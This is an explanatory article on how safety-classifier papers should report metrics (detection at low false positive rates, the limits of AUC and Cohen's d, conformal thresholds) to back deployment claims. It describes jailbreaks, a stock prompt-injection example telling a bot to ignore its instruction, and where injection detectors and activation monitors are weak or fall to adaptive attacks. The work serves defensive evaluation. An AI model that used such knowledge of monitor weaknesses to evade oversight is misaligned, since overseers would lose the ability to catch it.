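# Which Metrics Safety Classifier Papers Should Report to Support Claims about Deployment

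## Safety classifiers, their errors and the claims made for them

A safety classifier is a model that scores texts, exchanges or actions for harm or attack so that the surrounding system can block, escalate or log them. Companies that offer large language models use them to catch requests for help with hacking or biological weapons, and website owners use them to find abusive comments. All of these classifiers miss some harmful inputs and flag some harmless ones.

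Researchers test a safety classifier on labeled examples and often summarize the result in a single number, such as accuracy, F1 or the area under a curve. Some then call the classifier ready for use. This is a deployment claim, meaning a claim that the classifier will perform well on live traffic without disrupting harmless users more than is acceptable. The number can be correct and still not support the claim, for instance because attacks made up a far larger share of the test than they do of real traffic.

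### Where a safety classifier sits

The simplest place to put a safety classifier is in front of the model, where it scores each request before it reaches the model. *PromptShield* (Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues, 2025) describes two parties who might run it there. An application developer can check the requests that one application sends, or the model provider can check requests from all its customers. The provider has the harder job because its classifier must handle both casual chat and requests that software has assembled.

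A classifier can also check what the model writes. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, at first paired an input classifier with an output classifier that saw only the response. Some responses look harmless without the question, so *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which scores the response together with its prompt while the model is still writing. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, instead describes a probe, a small classifier whose input is the activations the model already computes as it processes a prompt. Reusing these activations makes the probe more than 10,000 times cheaper than using a language model as the classifier.

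Often the first classifier doesn't make the final decision. Kramár and colleagues also tried a version with two cut-offs, which passes inputs that score below the lower one, flags those above the upper one, and sends the rest to a larger language model. About 8% of inputs went to the larger model, and the combination made fewer errors than either part alone, though the error bars were wide. The pipeline in *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) runs from a filter of text patterns through a small classifier to a larger one, and a stage escalates whenever its confidence is within 0.15 of its decision boundary. In one of the systems that Cunningham and colleagues built, the first stage escalates roughly 10% of traffic. Escalating that many requests only takes more computing time, whereas refusing them would ruin the product.

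A flagged case may go to a weaker model or to a person. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says that a biology request that triggers a classifier on the Claude Fable 5 model goes to Opus 5, which is less capable in biology. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes classifiers that check the Astra model's reasoning and actions for unauthorised behaviour. If they pause a task in ChatGPT, the user may have to review the action before the task continues, but if the customer is using OpenAI's programming interface, the task stops. Because the same false alarm can briefly delay one customer's task and end another's, a reader can't judge an error rate without knowing what happens after a flag.

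A classifier's results are also separate from those of the model it guards. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for an earlier model. The 91.5% figure measures the effect of Astra's own refusal training and provides no information about the classifiers.

### Jailbreaks, prompt injections and toxic text

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce content its safeguards forbid. Suppose a quiz app's safeguards forbid its model to give away answers, and a player asks for a story in which a teacher reads the answer key aloud. If the model writes the story with the real answers in it, the player's request is a jailbreak.

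A prompt injection hides instructions in the data a model processes to divert it from its user's task. In an example from Jacob and colleagues, a bot is asked to summarise the Declaration of Independence, but a line added at the end tells it to ignore its previous instruction and output the word "Injected." A bot that prints the word has abandoned its user's task, although the word itself breaks no safety rule. The attacker is whoever added the instructions to the data, and the user is the victim, whereas in a jailbreak the user is the attacker. Jacob and colleagues conclude that ordinary chat should almost never contain an injection, because people have little reason to attack themselves, and that an injection detector that fires on chat is nearly always wrong. They suspect that some earlier detectors raise too many false alarms partly because their builders did not distinguish jailbreaks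 from injections.

Text can be toxic without attacking a model. For example, "Only a fool would give this film two stars" might count as toxic. Perspective API, a free service from Google's Jigsaw unit, scores comments for toxicity, which its *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* describes as "a rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment" that is likely to drive someone out of a discussion. The service runs until December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, but it will stay in the literature for a long time. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (2026) sorts 223 papers by how they used the service. In 83 of them, it was a baseline. Most of the rest used its scores to measure online speech or language models' output, so any errors in the scores carried over into their findings.

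Even within one subject, somebody has to decide what counts as harmful. In a July 2026 post on Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers, Anthropic sorted requests into four categories. It intends to block prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, and "high-risk dual use", such as penetration testing, where a professional breaks into a system to find its weak points. It allows benign work, such as debugging, and treats any block of that work as a probable false positive. The remaining category, "low-risk dual use", includes scanning publicly accessible systems, and Anthropic deliberately blocks a large fraction of it. An evaluator who labelled this category harmless would measure a higher false positive rate than one who left it out, even with the same classifier and traffic.

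### Counting the errors

Suppose a researcher tests a classifier on 1,000 attacks and 1,000 harmless inputs, and it flags 900 of the attacks and 10 of the harmless inputs. Every input falls into one of four cells ("positive" here means only that the classifier flagged it):

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attack | 900 true positives (TP) | 100 false negatives (FN) |
| Harmless | 10 false positives (FP) | 990 true negatives (TN) |

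The usual metrics are all ratios of these counts.

- True positive rate, the share of harmful inputs that the classifier flags, also called recall or detection rate: TP / (TP + FN) = 900 / 1,000 = 90%.
- False positive rate, the share of harmless inputs that it flags: FP / (FP + TN) = 10 / 1,000 = 1%.
- Precision, the share of flagged inputs that are harmful: TP / (TP + FP) = 900 / 910 = 98.9%.
- Accuracy, the share of all inputs that it gets right: (TP + TN) / 2,000 = 1,890 / 2,000 = 94.5%.
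- F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which works out as 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) = 1,800 / 1,910 = 94.2%.

The true positive rate uses only the top row of the table and the false positive rate only the bottom row, so neither depends on how many attacks the researcher collected. Precision, accuracy and F1 use both rows, so they do depend on it. If the test had included 100 attacks instead of 1,000, with the same true and false positive rates, precision would have been 90 / 100, or 90%.

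F1 also counts a missed attack and a false alarm equally, though few operators would consider them equally bad. There is still a decent practical case for reporting it, because it can be calculated from verdicts alone. *POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared 19 safety classifiers, several of them commercial services that return a verdict but no score. It therefore reported F1, recall and the false positive rate, none of which needs a score.

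### Scores, thresholds and the ROC curve

Most classifiers produce a score and flag an input when its score is above a threshold. The meaning of the score varies between classifiers. According to *Collective moderation of hate, toxicity, and extremity in online discussions* (2023), a Perspective toxicity score of 0.6 corresponds to 6 out of 10 human raters calling the comment toxic. For classifiers built on language models, a score can be taken from the probabilities the model gives to its possible answers, but Kang and colleagues saw no clear evidence that such scores work as calibrated probabilities of harm. A score can still rank inputs usefully when its absolute value means little.

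Moving the threshold trades one error for the other. Say the classifier in the test above used a threshold of 0.5, and the researcher tries two more on the same 2,000 inputs (the figures are invented):

| Threshold | Attacks flagged | Harmless flagged | True positive rate | False positive rate | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 700 | 1 | 70% | 0.1% | 82.3% |
| 0.5 | 900 | 10 | 90% | 1% | 94.2% |
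| 0.2 | 950 | 66 | 95% | 6.6% | 94.2% |

Each row gives an operating point, the pair of true and false positive rates that one threshold produces on given data. The thresholds of 0.2 and 0.5 have the same F1, but the classifier wrongly flags more than six times as many harmless users at 0.2. The threshold of 0.9 has the lowest F1, yet it may be the only acceptable one for a service with a lot of harmless traffic. F1 can hide the same kind of difference between real classifiers. *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token* (Manohararajah and Thangarasa, 2026) reports a safety classifier that scores slightly lower on F1 than the strongest open competitor, by less than one point, but flags fewer than half as many harmless prompts.

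The ROC curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every threshold. It starts at the bottom left, where the threshold is so high that the classifier flags nothing, and ends at the top right, where it flags everything. Random guessing gives the diagonal. The area under the curve (AUC) is the chance that a random harmful input scores higher than a random harmless one. Joining the three points in the table with straight lines gives an AUC of about 0.97. A badly chosen threshold can't lower the AUC, but the AUC can mislead because most of the area lies at false positive rates that no live service would accept.

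A deployed system needs specific thresholds. Kramár and colleagues chose theirs on separate validation data by minimising a weighted sum of errors, with the heaviest weight on false alarms. Cunningham and colleagues set the exchange classifier's threshold to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. For Fable 5, Anthropic instead gave priority to catching harmful requests. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin", a band of probably harmless requests that the classifiers deliberately block so that fewer harmful ones get through. Anthropic also kept a wide margin for the later Fable 5.1, but reports fewer false positives for that model than for Fable 5 at launch.

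### Three claims and the evidence for them

The most modest claim a paper can make is that a classifier's scores contain a signal, meaning that harmful inputs tend to score higher than harmless ones. Supporting this claim requires test inputs that weren't used in training, a gap too large to be chance, and a check that the gap doesn't come from an accident of the data, such as the attacks all being longer. An AUC well above 0.5 is enough to show the gap, as is a large effect size (the difference between the two groups' mean scores, divided by their spread). Cunningham and colleagues make this kind of claim when they suggest, from tests on a fixed set of jailbreaks, that probes pick up information that separate classifiers miss. A fixed set is enough here because they claim only that the probes contain a useful signal.

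A comparative claim is that classifier A ranks inputs better than classifier B on a given test. Both must score the same inputs under the same labels, and the difference must exceed sampling error. Showing both ROC curves also helps, since they can cross. Which classifier does better can depend on the test. In the results of Kang and colleagues, MDJudge 2 has a higher F1 than Granite Guardian (3B) on cybersecurity (89.1 against 85.0) but a lower one on law (65.6 against 80.2). These figures compare verdicts, not rankings, so a classifier that ranks inputs well but has a poor threshold would get a low F1.

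Jacob and colleagues compare detectors at a fixed false positive rate of 0.1%, so the results don't depend on each detector's default threshold. At that rate, their detector catches 65.3% of prompt injections and the best earlier one catches 9.4%. This is a large gap at a false positive rate that matters for deployment, but their detector had an advantage because they trained it on one part of their benchmark and tested all the detectors on another part.

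The third claim, that a classifier is fit for live use, has to be about a particular service. A hypothetical one, called the example service here, offers a language model to the public through a chat window and through applications that feed the model emails and web pages. It receives 1,000,000 requests a day, of which 1 in 10,000 is an attack, and a safety classifier scores every request before it reaches the model. The operator wants to know how many attacks will get through, how many harmless users the classifier will disturb, and whether the answers will hold once attackers start trying to evade the classifier. To answer these questions, a paper has to fix a threshold in advance and report both error rates at that threshold, on harmless inputs that resemble the service's own and on attacks by people who adapt to the defence. It also has to account for the base rate, the share of harmful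 inputs in the traffic, because a test set that is half attacks has 5,000 times the example service's share.

Cunningham and colleagues ran their final system on Anthropic's production traffic without letting it act, and it flagged 0.05% of that traffic. This share includes both harmful and harmless traffic, so it approximates the false positive rate only if attacks are very rare. An earlier system had refused 0.38%, and they name that rate and the computation it needed as limits on its use. People hired to break the final system spent more than 1,700 hours on it, and none found an attack that drew answers to all eight target questions as detailed as those of an unguarded model.

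Companies tend to announce figures for the burden on users but not for the attacks their classifiers miss. At Fable 5's launch, Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. In August 2026, it reported that an update had cut biology-related fallbacks to the weaker model by about 85%. It said the new classifier still "generally" fires on harmful content but gave no detection rate. The drop in fallbacks doesn't show how well the classifier detects harmful content, since switching it off would eliminate fallbacks entirely.

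Whether a classifier is fit for live use also depends on what the operator wants it to do. Google put probes into production based on findings like those of Kramár and colleagues, who write that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive attacks. That may be acceptable for a first filter that uses little compute and has other defences behind it, but it would not be if the classifier were the example service's only defence.

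## What AUC and effect sizes show, and what they leave out

AUC and effect size describe how well a classifier's scores separate harmful inputs from harmless ones overall. A live service needs a low false positive rate, and at that rate detection depends on how attacks score relative to the few highest-scoring harmless inputs. Overall separation can be a poor guide to this.

### What the two numbers measure

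Let S₁ be the score of a randomly chosen harmful input and S₀ the score of a randomly chosen harmless one. Then

AUC = P(S₁ > S₀) + ½ P(S₁ = S₀).

To calculate AUC on a test set, a researcher compares every harmful input with every harmless one, counts 1 when the harmful input scores higher and ½ for a tie, and divides the total by the number of pairs. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, calculated it for a probe meant to detect prompt injections from the activations of an agent that operates web pages. Their test had about 20 injected steps and 200 clean ones, or roughly 4,000 pairs. Steps from the same browsing task resemble each other, which makes the pairs far from independent, so Li and colleagues resampled whole tasks to compute confidence intervals.

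AUC is the true positive rate averaged evenly over false positive rates from 0 to 1. False positive rates below 1% make up a hundredth of that range, so they contribute at most 0.01 to the AUC. A classifier that caught nothing at false positive rates below 1% and everything at higher rates would have an AUC of 0.99.

Cohen's d is the effect size that takes the pooled standard deviation of the two groups as its measure of spread:

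d = (m₁ − m₀) / s, where s² = [(n₁ − 1)s₁² + (n₀ − 1)s₀²] / (n₁ + n₀ − 2).

The letters m, s and n stand for a group's mean, standard deviation and size, and the subscript identifies the group. By convention, a d of 0.8 counts as large.

AUC depends only on the order of the scores, whereas d depends on their values. Suppose three harmless inputs score 1, 2 and 3, and three attacks score 4, 5 and 6. The AUC is 1 and d is 3. If the last attack scored 60 instead of 6, the classifier would still separate the groups perfectly and the AUC would still be 1, but d would drop to 0.93 because the attack scores would be more spread out. d can also change when a researcher reports log-odds instead of probabilities, even though thresholds can still divide the inputs in the same ways.

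### From a gap in means to a detection rate

If both sets of scores follow normal distributions with equal spread, d determines the whole ROC curve. Shifting or rescaling all the scores leaves the curve unchanged, so let the harmless scores have mean 0, the harmful scores mean d, and both a standard deviation of 1. The difference S₁ − S₀ is then normal with mean d and variance 2. It is positive with probability

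AUC = Φ(d/√2),

where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below x. For a false positive rate of α, the threshold has to be at z, the 1 − α quantile of the harmless scores, which is 2.326 for 1% and 3.090 for 0.1%. A harmful input exceeds it with probability

true positive rate = Φ(d − z).

| d | AUC | True positive rate at 1% false positives | True positive rate at 0.1% false positives |
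| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.760 | 9% | 2% |
| 2 | 0.921 | 37% | 14% |
| 3 | 0.983 | 75% | 46% |
| 4 | 0.998 | 95% | 82% |

A classifier with an effect size that a psychologist would call large therefore misses nine attacks in ten at a false positive rate of 1%. A classifier with a respectable-looking AUC of 0.921 would miss about 86 of the example service's 100 daily attacks at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Between the last two rows, the AUC rises by only 0.015, while detection at a false positive rate of 0.1% rises from 46% to 82%.

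Small samples make the translation even less certain. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026), a study of whether language models can control their own internal representations, gives the standard error of d as

SE = √[(n₁ + n₀)/(n₁n₀) + d²/(2(n₁ + n₀))].

With 100 attacks, 100 harmless inputs and a measured d of 2, the standard error is 0.17 and the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.66 to 2.34. In the normal model, that interval corresponds to an AUC between 0.88 and 0.95, and to a true positive rate between 25% and 51% at 1% false positives. If a paper reports only d = 2, readers can't tell whether the classifier catches a quarter or half of attacks at that false positive rate.

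### When harmless inputs look like attacks

The table is too optimistic if some harmless inputs closely resemble attacks. A nurse may ask about lethal doses, or a programmer may paste in malware to find out what it does. Inputs like these give the harmless scores a heavier upper tail than a normal distribution has. When Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of jailbreaks inside language models in *What Intermediate Layers Know*, they deliberately included a harmless dataset containing prompts written in a style close to harmful requests. Their signal separated these prompts from attacks less well.

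To see how much a few lookalikes can matter, we can replace 2% of the harmless inputs in the d = 3 row with lookalikes whose scores have the same distribution as the attacks'.

| | No lookalikes | 2% lookalikes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cohen's d | 3.00 | 2.82 |
| AUC | 0.983 | 0.973 |
| True positive rate at 1% false positives | 75% | 45% |
| True positive rate at 0.1% false positives | 46% | 5% |

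Both summary numbers barely change, while detection at a 0.1% false positive rate falls by a factor of nine. The normal formula would still give 39% detection for a d of 2.82. Detection falls because any threshold that flags a share T of the attacks also flags a share T of the lookalikes. Since lookalikes make up 2% of harmless inputs, they alone produce a false positive rate of 0.02 × T. To keep that rate at or below 0.1%, T can't exceed 0.001 / 0.02, or 5%. Better separation of the other 98% of harmless inputs would raise the AUC but not this 5% limit.

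### Arguments from effect size to detection

*Hiding in Plain Text* (Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues, 2026) uses Cohen's d to build a detector for jailbreaks that keep a harmful goal but change its framing, such as a request for help with cheating in an exam, presented as a film script. The detector, FrameShield, learns what harmless framings look like in a model's activations and scores a new prompt by how far it departs from them. One version reads the model's final layer. Another calculates d between harmless and harmful calibration prompts for layers in the second half of the model, then reads the layer where d is largest, on the grounds that it separates the two groups most strongly.

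If a larger d meant better detection, the second version should do at least as well as the first. Its accuracy was higher on six of eight models, with a large gain on Llama2-7B (from 0.58 to 0.80), but it fell from 0.82 to 0.76 on Llama3-8B and from 0.79 to 0.76 on Mistral-7B. Farzam and colleagues think the likely cause is that training converged poorly on some layers of these two models, so d may not be the only cause of the failures. But even with perfect training, the layer with the largest d is guaranteed to detect best only if the score distributions have the same shape at every layer. FrameShield's score is a squared distance, which tends to produce a long upper tail, and that tail may be longer at some layers than at others.

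Farzam and colleagues could have chosen the layer more directly, by its true positive rate at 5% false positives. FrameShield's threshold is at the 95th percentile of the expected harmless scores, so it should flag about 5% of harmless prompts. The calibration prompts used to compute d for each layer are enough to compute this true positive rate too.

The step from averages to individual inputs also appears outside jailbreak research. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) examines features, which are components that a second network extracts from a model's activations. For each of several models and layers, it ranks the features by d between reasoning text and other text and averages d over the top 100. The averages range from 0.675 to 1.043, and the paper concludes that features can "reliably distinguish" the two kinds of text "at a statistical level".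 The phrase "at a statistical level" is a necessary qualification because, in the normal model, these values correspond to AUCs of 0.68 to 0.77, and a single such feature would catch between 5% and 10% of reasoning texts at a false positive rate of 1%. A classifier that combined many features could do much better if their errors were fairly independent, but the average d does not measure independence.

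*Do System Prompts Leave Behavioral Fingerprints?* (2026) is more careful to separate effect size from detection. It examines whether one can recognise a copied system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model) from the model's outputs. On average, the choice of prompt explains 24.4% of the variation in outputs, well above the conventional threshold for a large effect. The paper describes this influence as "a necessary but not sufficient condition for detection" and tests detection separately.

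A classifier's scores must differ somewhat between attacks and harmless inputs, but the effect size doesn't have to be large for it to catch attacks at a low false positive rate. If a classifier scores 90% of attacks exactly like harmless inputs and the other 10% six standard deviations higher, its d is only 0.37, yet it catches 10% of attacks at a false positive rate of 0.1%. The classifier with d = 1 in the first table catches 2%. A reviewer who dismisses a detector for its small effect size could therefore be making the same mistake as an author who promotes one for its large effect size, which is to judge it by effect size alone.

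### Equal AUCs, opposite classifiers

AUC has the same weakness. Consider two invented classifiers:

- Classifier A gives 80% of attacks higher scores than any harmless input. It can't tell the other 20% from harmless inputs, and ranks them at random among those.
- Classifier B gives 80% of harmless inputs lower scores than any attack. It can't tell the other 20% from attacks.

For A, 80% of attacks score higher than every harmless input, and the other 20% score higher than a random harmless input half the time, so the AUC is 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9. The same sum gives 0.9 for B. A's ROC curve rises vertically to 80% detection, then climbs slowly to the top right corner. B's is a steep line from the origin that reaches 100% detection at a false positive rate of 20%.

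| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AUC | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| True positive rate at 0.1% false positives | 80% | 0.5% |
| True positive rate at 1% false positives | 80% | 5% |
| False positive rate needed to catch 99% of attacks | 95% | 20% |

A is useful for blocking requests outright, but B is worthless for that purpose. B could be the better first stage of a pipeline that sends suspicious inputs to a stronger model, because it clears 80% of harmless traffic without missing an attack. A would have to send nearly everything to the stronger model to avoid missing any attacks.

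Real detectors can diverge in this way too. The benchmark by Jacob and colleagues includes PromptGuard, a detector from Meta, and InjecGuard, a smaller one from other researchers. PromptGuard has the higher AUC by a wide margin, but at 1% false positives InjecGuard catches more:

| Detector | AUC | Caught at 1% | At 0.5% | At 0.1% | At 0.05% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PromptGuard | 0.874 | 12.8% | 12.4% | 9.4% | 1.5% |
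| InjecGuard | 0.765 | 20.4% | 16.3% | 6.6% | 4.3% |

If the scores were normally distributed with equal variance, these AUCs would imply that PromptGuard catches 24% of injections at a 1% false positive rate and InjecGuard catches 10%. PromptGuard actually catches about half the predicted share, and InjecGuard about twice. The same benchmark contains a second reversal, between two sizes of the FLAN-T5 model that Jacob and colleagues trained as detectors. The large model has a higher AUC than the base model (0.985 against 0.971) but catches fewer injections at a 1% false positive rate (55.6% against 70.7%).

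Jacob and colleagues conclude that InjecGuard beats PromptGuard when false positives have to be rare. That holds at three of the four false positive rates, but PromptGuard is ahead again at 0.1%. The test had about 24,000 inputs, so a false positive rate of 0.05% amounts to at most a dozen harmless inputs, and a few unusual ones could change which detector ranks higher. The reversal at 1% is good evidence against relying on AUC, but the lowest rates involve too few false positives to show which detector is better there.

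OpenAI's *Prompt Injection Detection*, a documentation page for its Guardrails software, contains a more extreme example. The software prompts a language model to judge whether an agent's function calls, and the data they return, fit the user's request. The score is the confidence value the model outputs, between 0 and 1. OpenAI tested six models on 1,000 synthetic conversations, half of which contained a misaligned action, such as a bank transfer after a question about the weather. Five models had AUCs of at least 0.993 and caught at least 98.6% of the misaligned actions at a false positive rate of 1%. The sixth, gpt-4.1-nano, had an AUC of 0.943 but caught none of them at that false positive rate.

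Despite the zero, gpt-4.1-nano can recognise attacks. OpenAI also reports its precision at three levels of recall, and since the test had 500 cases of each kind, one can calculate the false positive rates. The model catches 80% of bad cases at a false positive rate of about 1.5%, 90% at about 17%, and 95% at about 42%. The zero probably arose because the model gave its highest confidence to at least six harmless conversations. A rate of 1% allows only five out of 500, so any threshold low enough to flag something would exceed it. An operator who could accept 1.5% might still find the model usable, but one who needed 1% would not. Neither operator could tell from the AUC of 0.943 that the model catches 80% of bad cases at 1.5%, or that it has no usable threshold at 1%.

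Other models have ties at the top of the scale too. Jacob and colleagues also enter 0% wherever no threshold reaches the desired rate, and one of their own detectors gets 0% at the 0.05% rate despite an AUC of 0.976. Authors who use a language model's stated confidence as a score should check how many distinct values the model produces, particularly near the top.

### What AUC is good for

AUC is still useful for some purposes. Researchers often don't know what threshold the operator will use, and they can compute AUC without choosing one. Unlike precision and F1, AUC also doesn't depend on the share of attacks in the test set.

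AUC also varies much less between data splits than the true positive rate at a strict false positive limit. Akinrele and Gowda (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, trained and tested detectors on three different splits of their data. A detector based on the DeBERTa language model had a mean AUC of 0.986, with a standard deviation of 0.006. Its true positive rate at 1% false positives averaged 74%, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points. A simple detector based on word frequencies averaged 28% on the same measure, with a standard deviation of 23 points, while the standard deviation of its AUC was 0.016. Each test split had 40 harmless prompts, and 1% of 40 is less than one prompt, so the true positive rate depended on the single highest-scoring harmless prompt. With so few harmless prompts, AUC is more informative because all of them contribute to it. However,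 a test set this small can't support a claim about low false positive rates, and AUC can't replace that missing evidence.

AUC is close to ideal for supporting a claim that some signal exists. Nikolenko and colleagues studied whether a model's uncertainty about the next token changes in a characteristic way as it reads a jailbreak. They found that the trend in uncertainty over the course of the prompt separates jailbreaks from harmless prompts, most clearly in the middle layers, while the average level helps little. They chose AUC so that the result wouldn't depend on a threshold, and they describe their work as a diagnosis of the signal, "rather than a finished detector".

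In two of the three models that Nikolenko and colleagues studied, uncertainty falls as a jailbreak proceeds, and in the third it rises. Reversing a score turns an AUC of 0.3 into 0.7, so researchers who pick the direction after seeing the results can make noise look like a signal. The team avoided this by estimating the direction for each model on separate data and keeping it fixed.

Even a sound AUC doesn't show what a classifier is detecting. Li and colleagues tested a probe that distinguished clean screenshots from screenshots with a malicious banner with an AUC of 0.998. They then replaced the banner's text with gibberish of equal length and kept the banner in the same place. When they compared malicious banners with gibberish ones, the confidence interval for the AUC included 0.5, the value for guessing. The probe may mostly have detected the banner's presence, though with 20 examples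 of each kind they couldn't rule out moderate sensitivity to its content.

For injections hidden in text, they trained a simple model on four numbers, including how much longer the injection made the prompt. This model reached an AUC of 1.000, while the probes reached 0.705 and 0.771. It wouldn't work in live use, where there is no clean version to compare against, but it shows that a classifier could pass the test without using the injection's content. They think such an AUC supports at most the claim that a probe "distinguishes clean from this attack surface on this split".

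AUC also suits a first comparison of candidates, provided that the differences are large and someone checks the curves at low false positive rates before choosing. In one test by Akinrele and Gowda, a detector based on sentence embeddings had an AUC of 0.828 and one that combined several detectors had 0.802, so readers who saw only the AUCs would have thought the two nearly equivalent. At a 1% false positive rate, the embedding detector caught 18.7% of attacks and the combined detector caught 2.2%. At 10%, the combined detector was slightly ahead (55.2% against 52.7%).

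AUC doesn't help compare two classifiers when one gives only yes-or-no verdicts, because those verdicts provide a single operating point rather than a curve. In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) asked whether monitors that read a model's activations catch more harmful prompts than the model already refuses. They set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged as many harmless prompts as the model refused. Monitors that read the activations just before the reply then caught 44% of harmful prompts, while refusals caught 32%. Without this matching, a monitor could have caught more harmful prompts just by flagging more prompts overall. The gain still overstates what such a monitor adds, because it largely followed the model's own decision to refuse, and some of it came from refusals that an automatic search for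 stock phrases had missed.

### Partial AUC and log-space AUROC

Partial AUC is a compromise that measures the area under the ROC curve only over the false positive rates that matter, from 0 up to a limit β. Dividing it by β gives the average true positive rate over that range, which is easier to interpret. With a limit of 10%, the two invented classifiers that tied at an AUC of 0.90 have average true positive rates of 0.81 (A) and 0.25 (B).

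Partial AUC still favours the upper end of its range. With a limit of 10%, nine tenths of the weight falls on false positive rates between 1% and 10%, and only a hundredth on rates below 0.1%. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, avoid this by spacing the false positive rates evenly on a logarithmic scale (AUROC is another name for AUC). Scaled so that a perfect classifier gets 1, their measure is

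log-space AUROC = [1 / ln(b/a)] × ∫ TPR(α) dα/α, taken from α = a to α = b,

with a = 0.001 and b = 0.1. Half of the weight now goes to false positive rates between 0.1% and 1%, and half to those between 1% and 10%. The lower limit has to be above zero because a logarithmic scale never reaches zero. Classifier A scores 0.80 on this measure and B scores 0.11. Random guessing scores about 0.02, so a value of 0.5, which would be worthless as an ordinary AUC, is a real achievement here.

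Cunningham, Peng and colleagues wanted to know how little extra computation they would need to detect requests about biological weapons if they reused the guarded model's computation, so they had to rank probes, partly retrained models and separate classifiers of several sizes. They rejected ordinary AUC as unreliable at low false positive rates, and the true positive rate at a single false positive rate as too noisy. On log-space AUROC, retraining only the last layer of the large model did slightly better than a separate classifier that would increase computation by about 25%.

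The range's upper limit, a 10% false positive rate, is far higher than a live service could accept, but the paper's harmless test set contained many borderline prompts, and its authors expected much lower rates on ordinary traffic. If another paper used the same range on a test set of everyday chat, it would average over rates that no operator would use. Authors should therefore choose a range that suits their harmless data, and do so before they see the results, since a different range can change which classifier scores best.

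The measure also shows that the difference between PromptGuard and InjecGuard is small compared with the share of injections both miss. Averaged over false positive rates from 0.05% to 1%, PromptGuard catches about 10% of injections and InjecGuard about 12%, so each misses roughly nine in ten. These are rough averages, obtained by joining the detectors' four published points with straight lines on a logarithmic axis.

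## Setting the threshold and reporting detection at a low false positive rate

Measures that average over a range of false positive rates help researchers choose between classifiers, but a live service runs at one threshold. Authors who want to support a deployment claim can get from a classifier to a reportable result in five steps:

1. Work out the highest false positive rate the service can bear.
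2. Find the threshold that gives this rate on harmless validation data.
3. Freeze the classifier and the threshold.
4. Run them on separate test data and report the true and false positive rates they achieve there.
5. Plot the whole ROC curve with a logarithmic axis for the false positive rate.

### From wrongful flags to a threshold

If a service receives N harmless requests a day and can tolerate W wrongful flags, the highest acceptable false positive rate is α = W / N. Suppose the example service has ten reviewers who can each handle 100 flagged requests a day, or 1,000 in total. Nearly all of its 1,000,000 daily requests are harmless, so α is about 1,000 / 1,000,000, or 0.1%. If the service refused flagged requests instead of reviewing them, its operator might accept only 100 wrongful flags a day, and α would be about 0.01%.

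Small errors in this rate create a lot of extra work for reviewers. *ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) describes a security team that screens 50,000 emails a day, of which 1% are phishing. At a false positive rate of 1%, the classifier sends about 500 legitimate emails a day to the team's analysts. At 1.5%, it sends about 750, although the difference between the two rates would look trivial in a balanced test.

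When several classifiers guard one model, the false positive limit has to apply to the combined system. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic's first paper on its input and output classifiers, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) report that a prototype that prioritized robustness refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic. For the next version, they tried many pairs of thresholds and kept the pair that caught the most jailbreaks within three limits on the guarded system's false positive rate. The rate could be at most 5% on single-turn WildChat queries, at most 0.5 percentage points above the unguarded model's on multi-turn WildChat conversations, and at most 5 percentage points above the unguarded model's on OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones.

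A researcher needs only harmless inputs to find the threshold. With 10,000 of them and an α of 0.1%, the researcher sorts their scores, sets the threshold at the eleventh highest, and flags only inputs that score above it. At most ten of the 10,000 are then false positives.

Bista and colleagues use a slightly stricter rule from conformal prediction, a family of methods that turn scores into decisions with a guaranteed error rate. They compare each new input x with n harmless calibration inputs and compute

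p(x) = (1 + number of calibration inputs that score at least as high as x) / (n + 1).

The system flags x if p(x) ≤ α. With 2,000 calibration inputs and an α of 1%, it flags x if no more than 19 of them score at least as high as x. The guarantee requires the new harmless input to be exchangeable with the calibration inputs, meaning that every ordering of the 2,001 scores is equally likely. The new input then has a 20 in 2,001 chance of landing in the top 20, which is just under 1%, whatever the shape of the score distribution. Since p(x) can't be smaller than 1/(n + 1), the system can't flag anything at an α of 0.1% with fewer than 999 calibration inputs, or at 0.01% with fewer than 9,999.

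This guarantee holds on average over all the calibration sets a researcher might have drawn. For 2,000 inputs without tied scores, the threshold's true false positive rate varies around 1% with a standard deviation of about 0.2 percentage points, so nearly half of all calibration sets would give a rate above 1%. An operator who wants 95% confidence that the true rate is below 1% should set the threshold at the 13th-highest calibration score instead of the 20th.

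Bista and colleagues tested how the number of calibration emails affects the false positive rate of a phishing classifier built on BERT, a small language model. With a target of 1%, the achieved rate averaged 0.6% for every calibration size they tried, but its standard deviation fell from 0.6 percentage points with 100 emails to 0.3 with 500 and 0.2 with 1,000. They recommend at least 1,000 harmless examples. A target of 0.1% would need about ten times as many for the same relative precision.

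### What the frozen threshold achieves

Everything that affects the score has to be frozen before calibration, including the prompt if the classifier is a prompted language model. Bista and colleagues train and validate the classifier, freeze it, calibrate the threshold on fresh harmless data, and only then deploy it. They would repeat the calibration after any change to the model or prompt.
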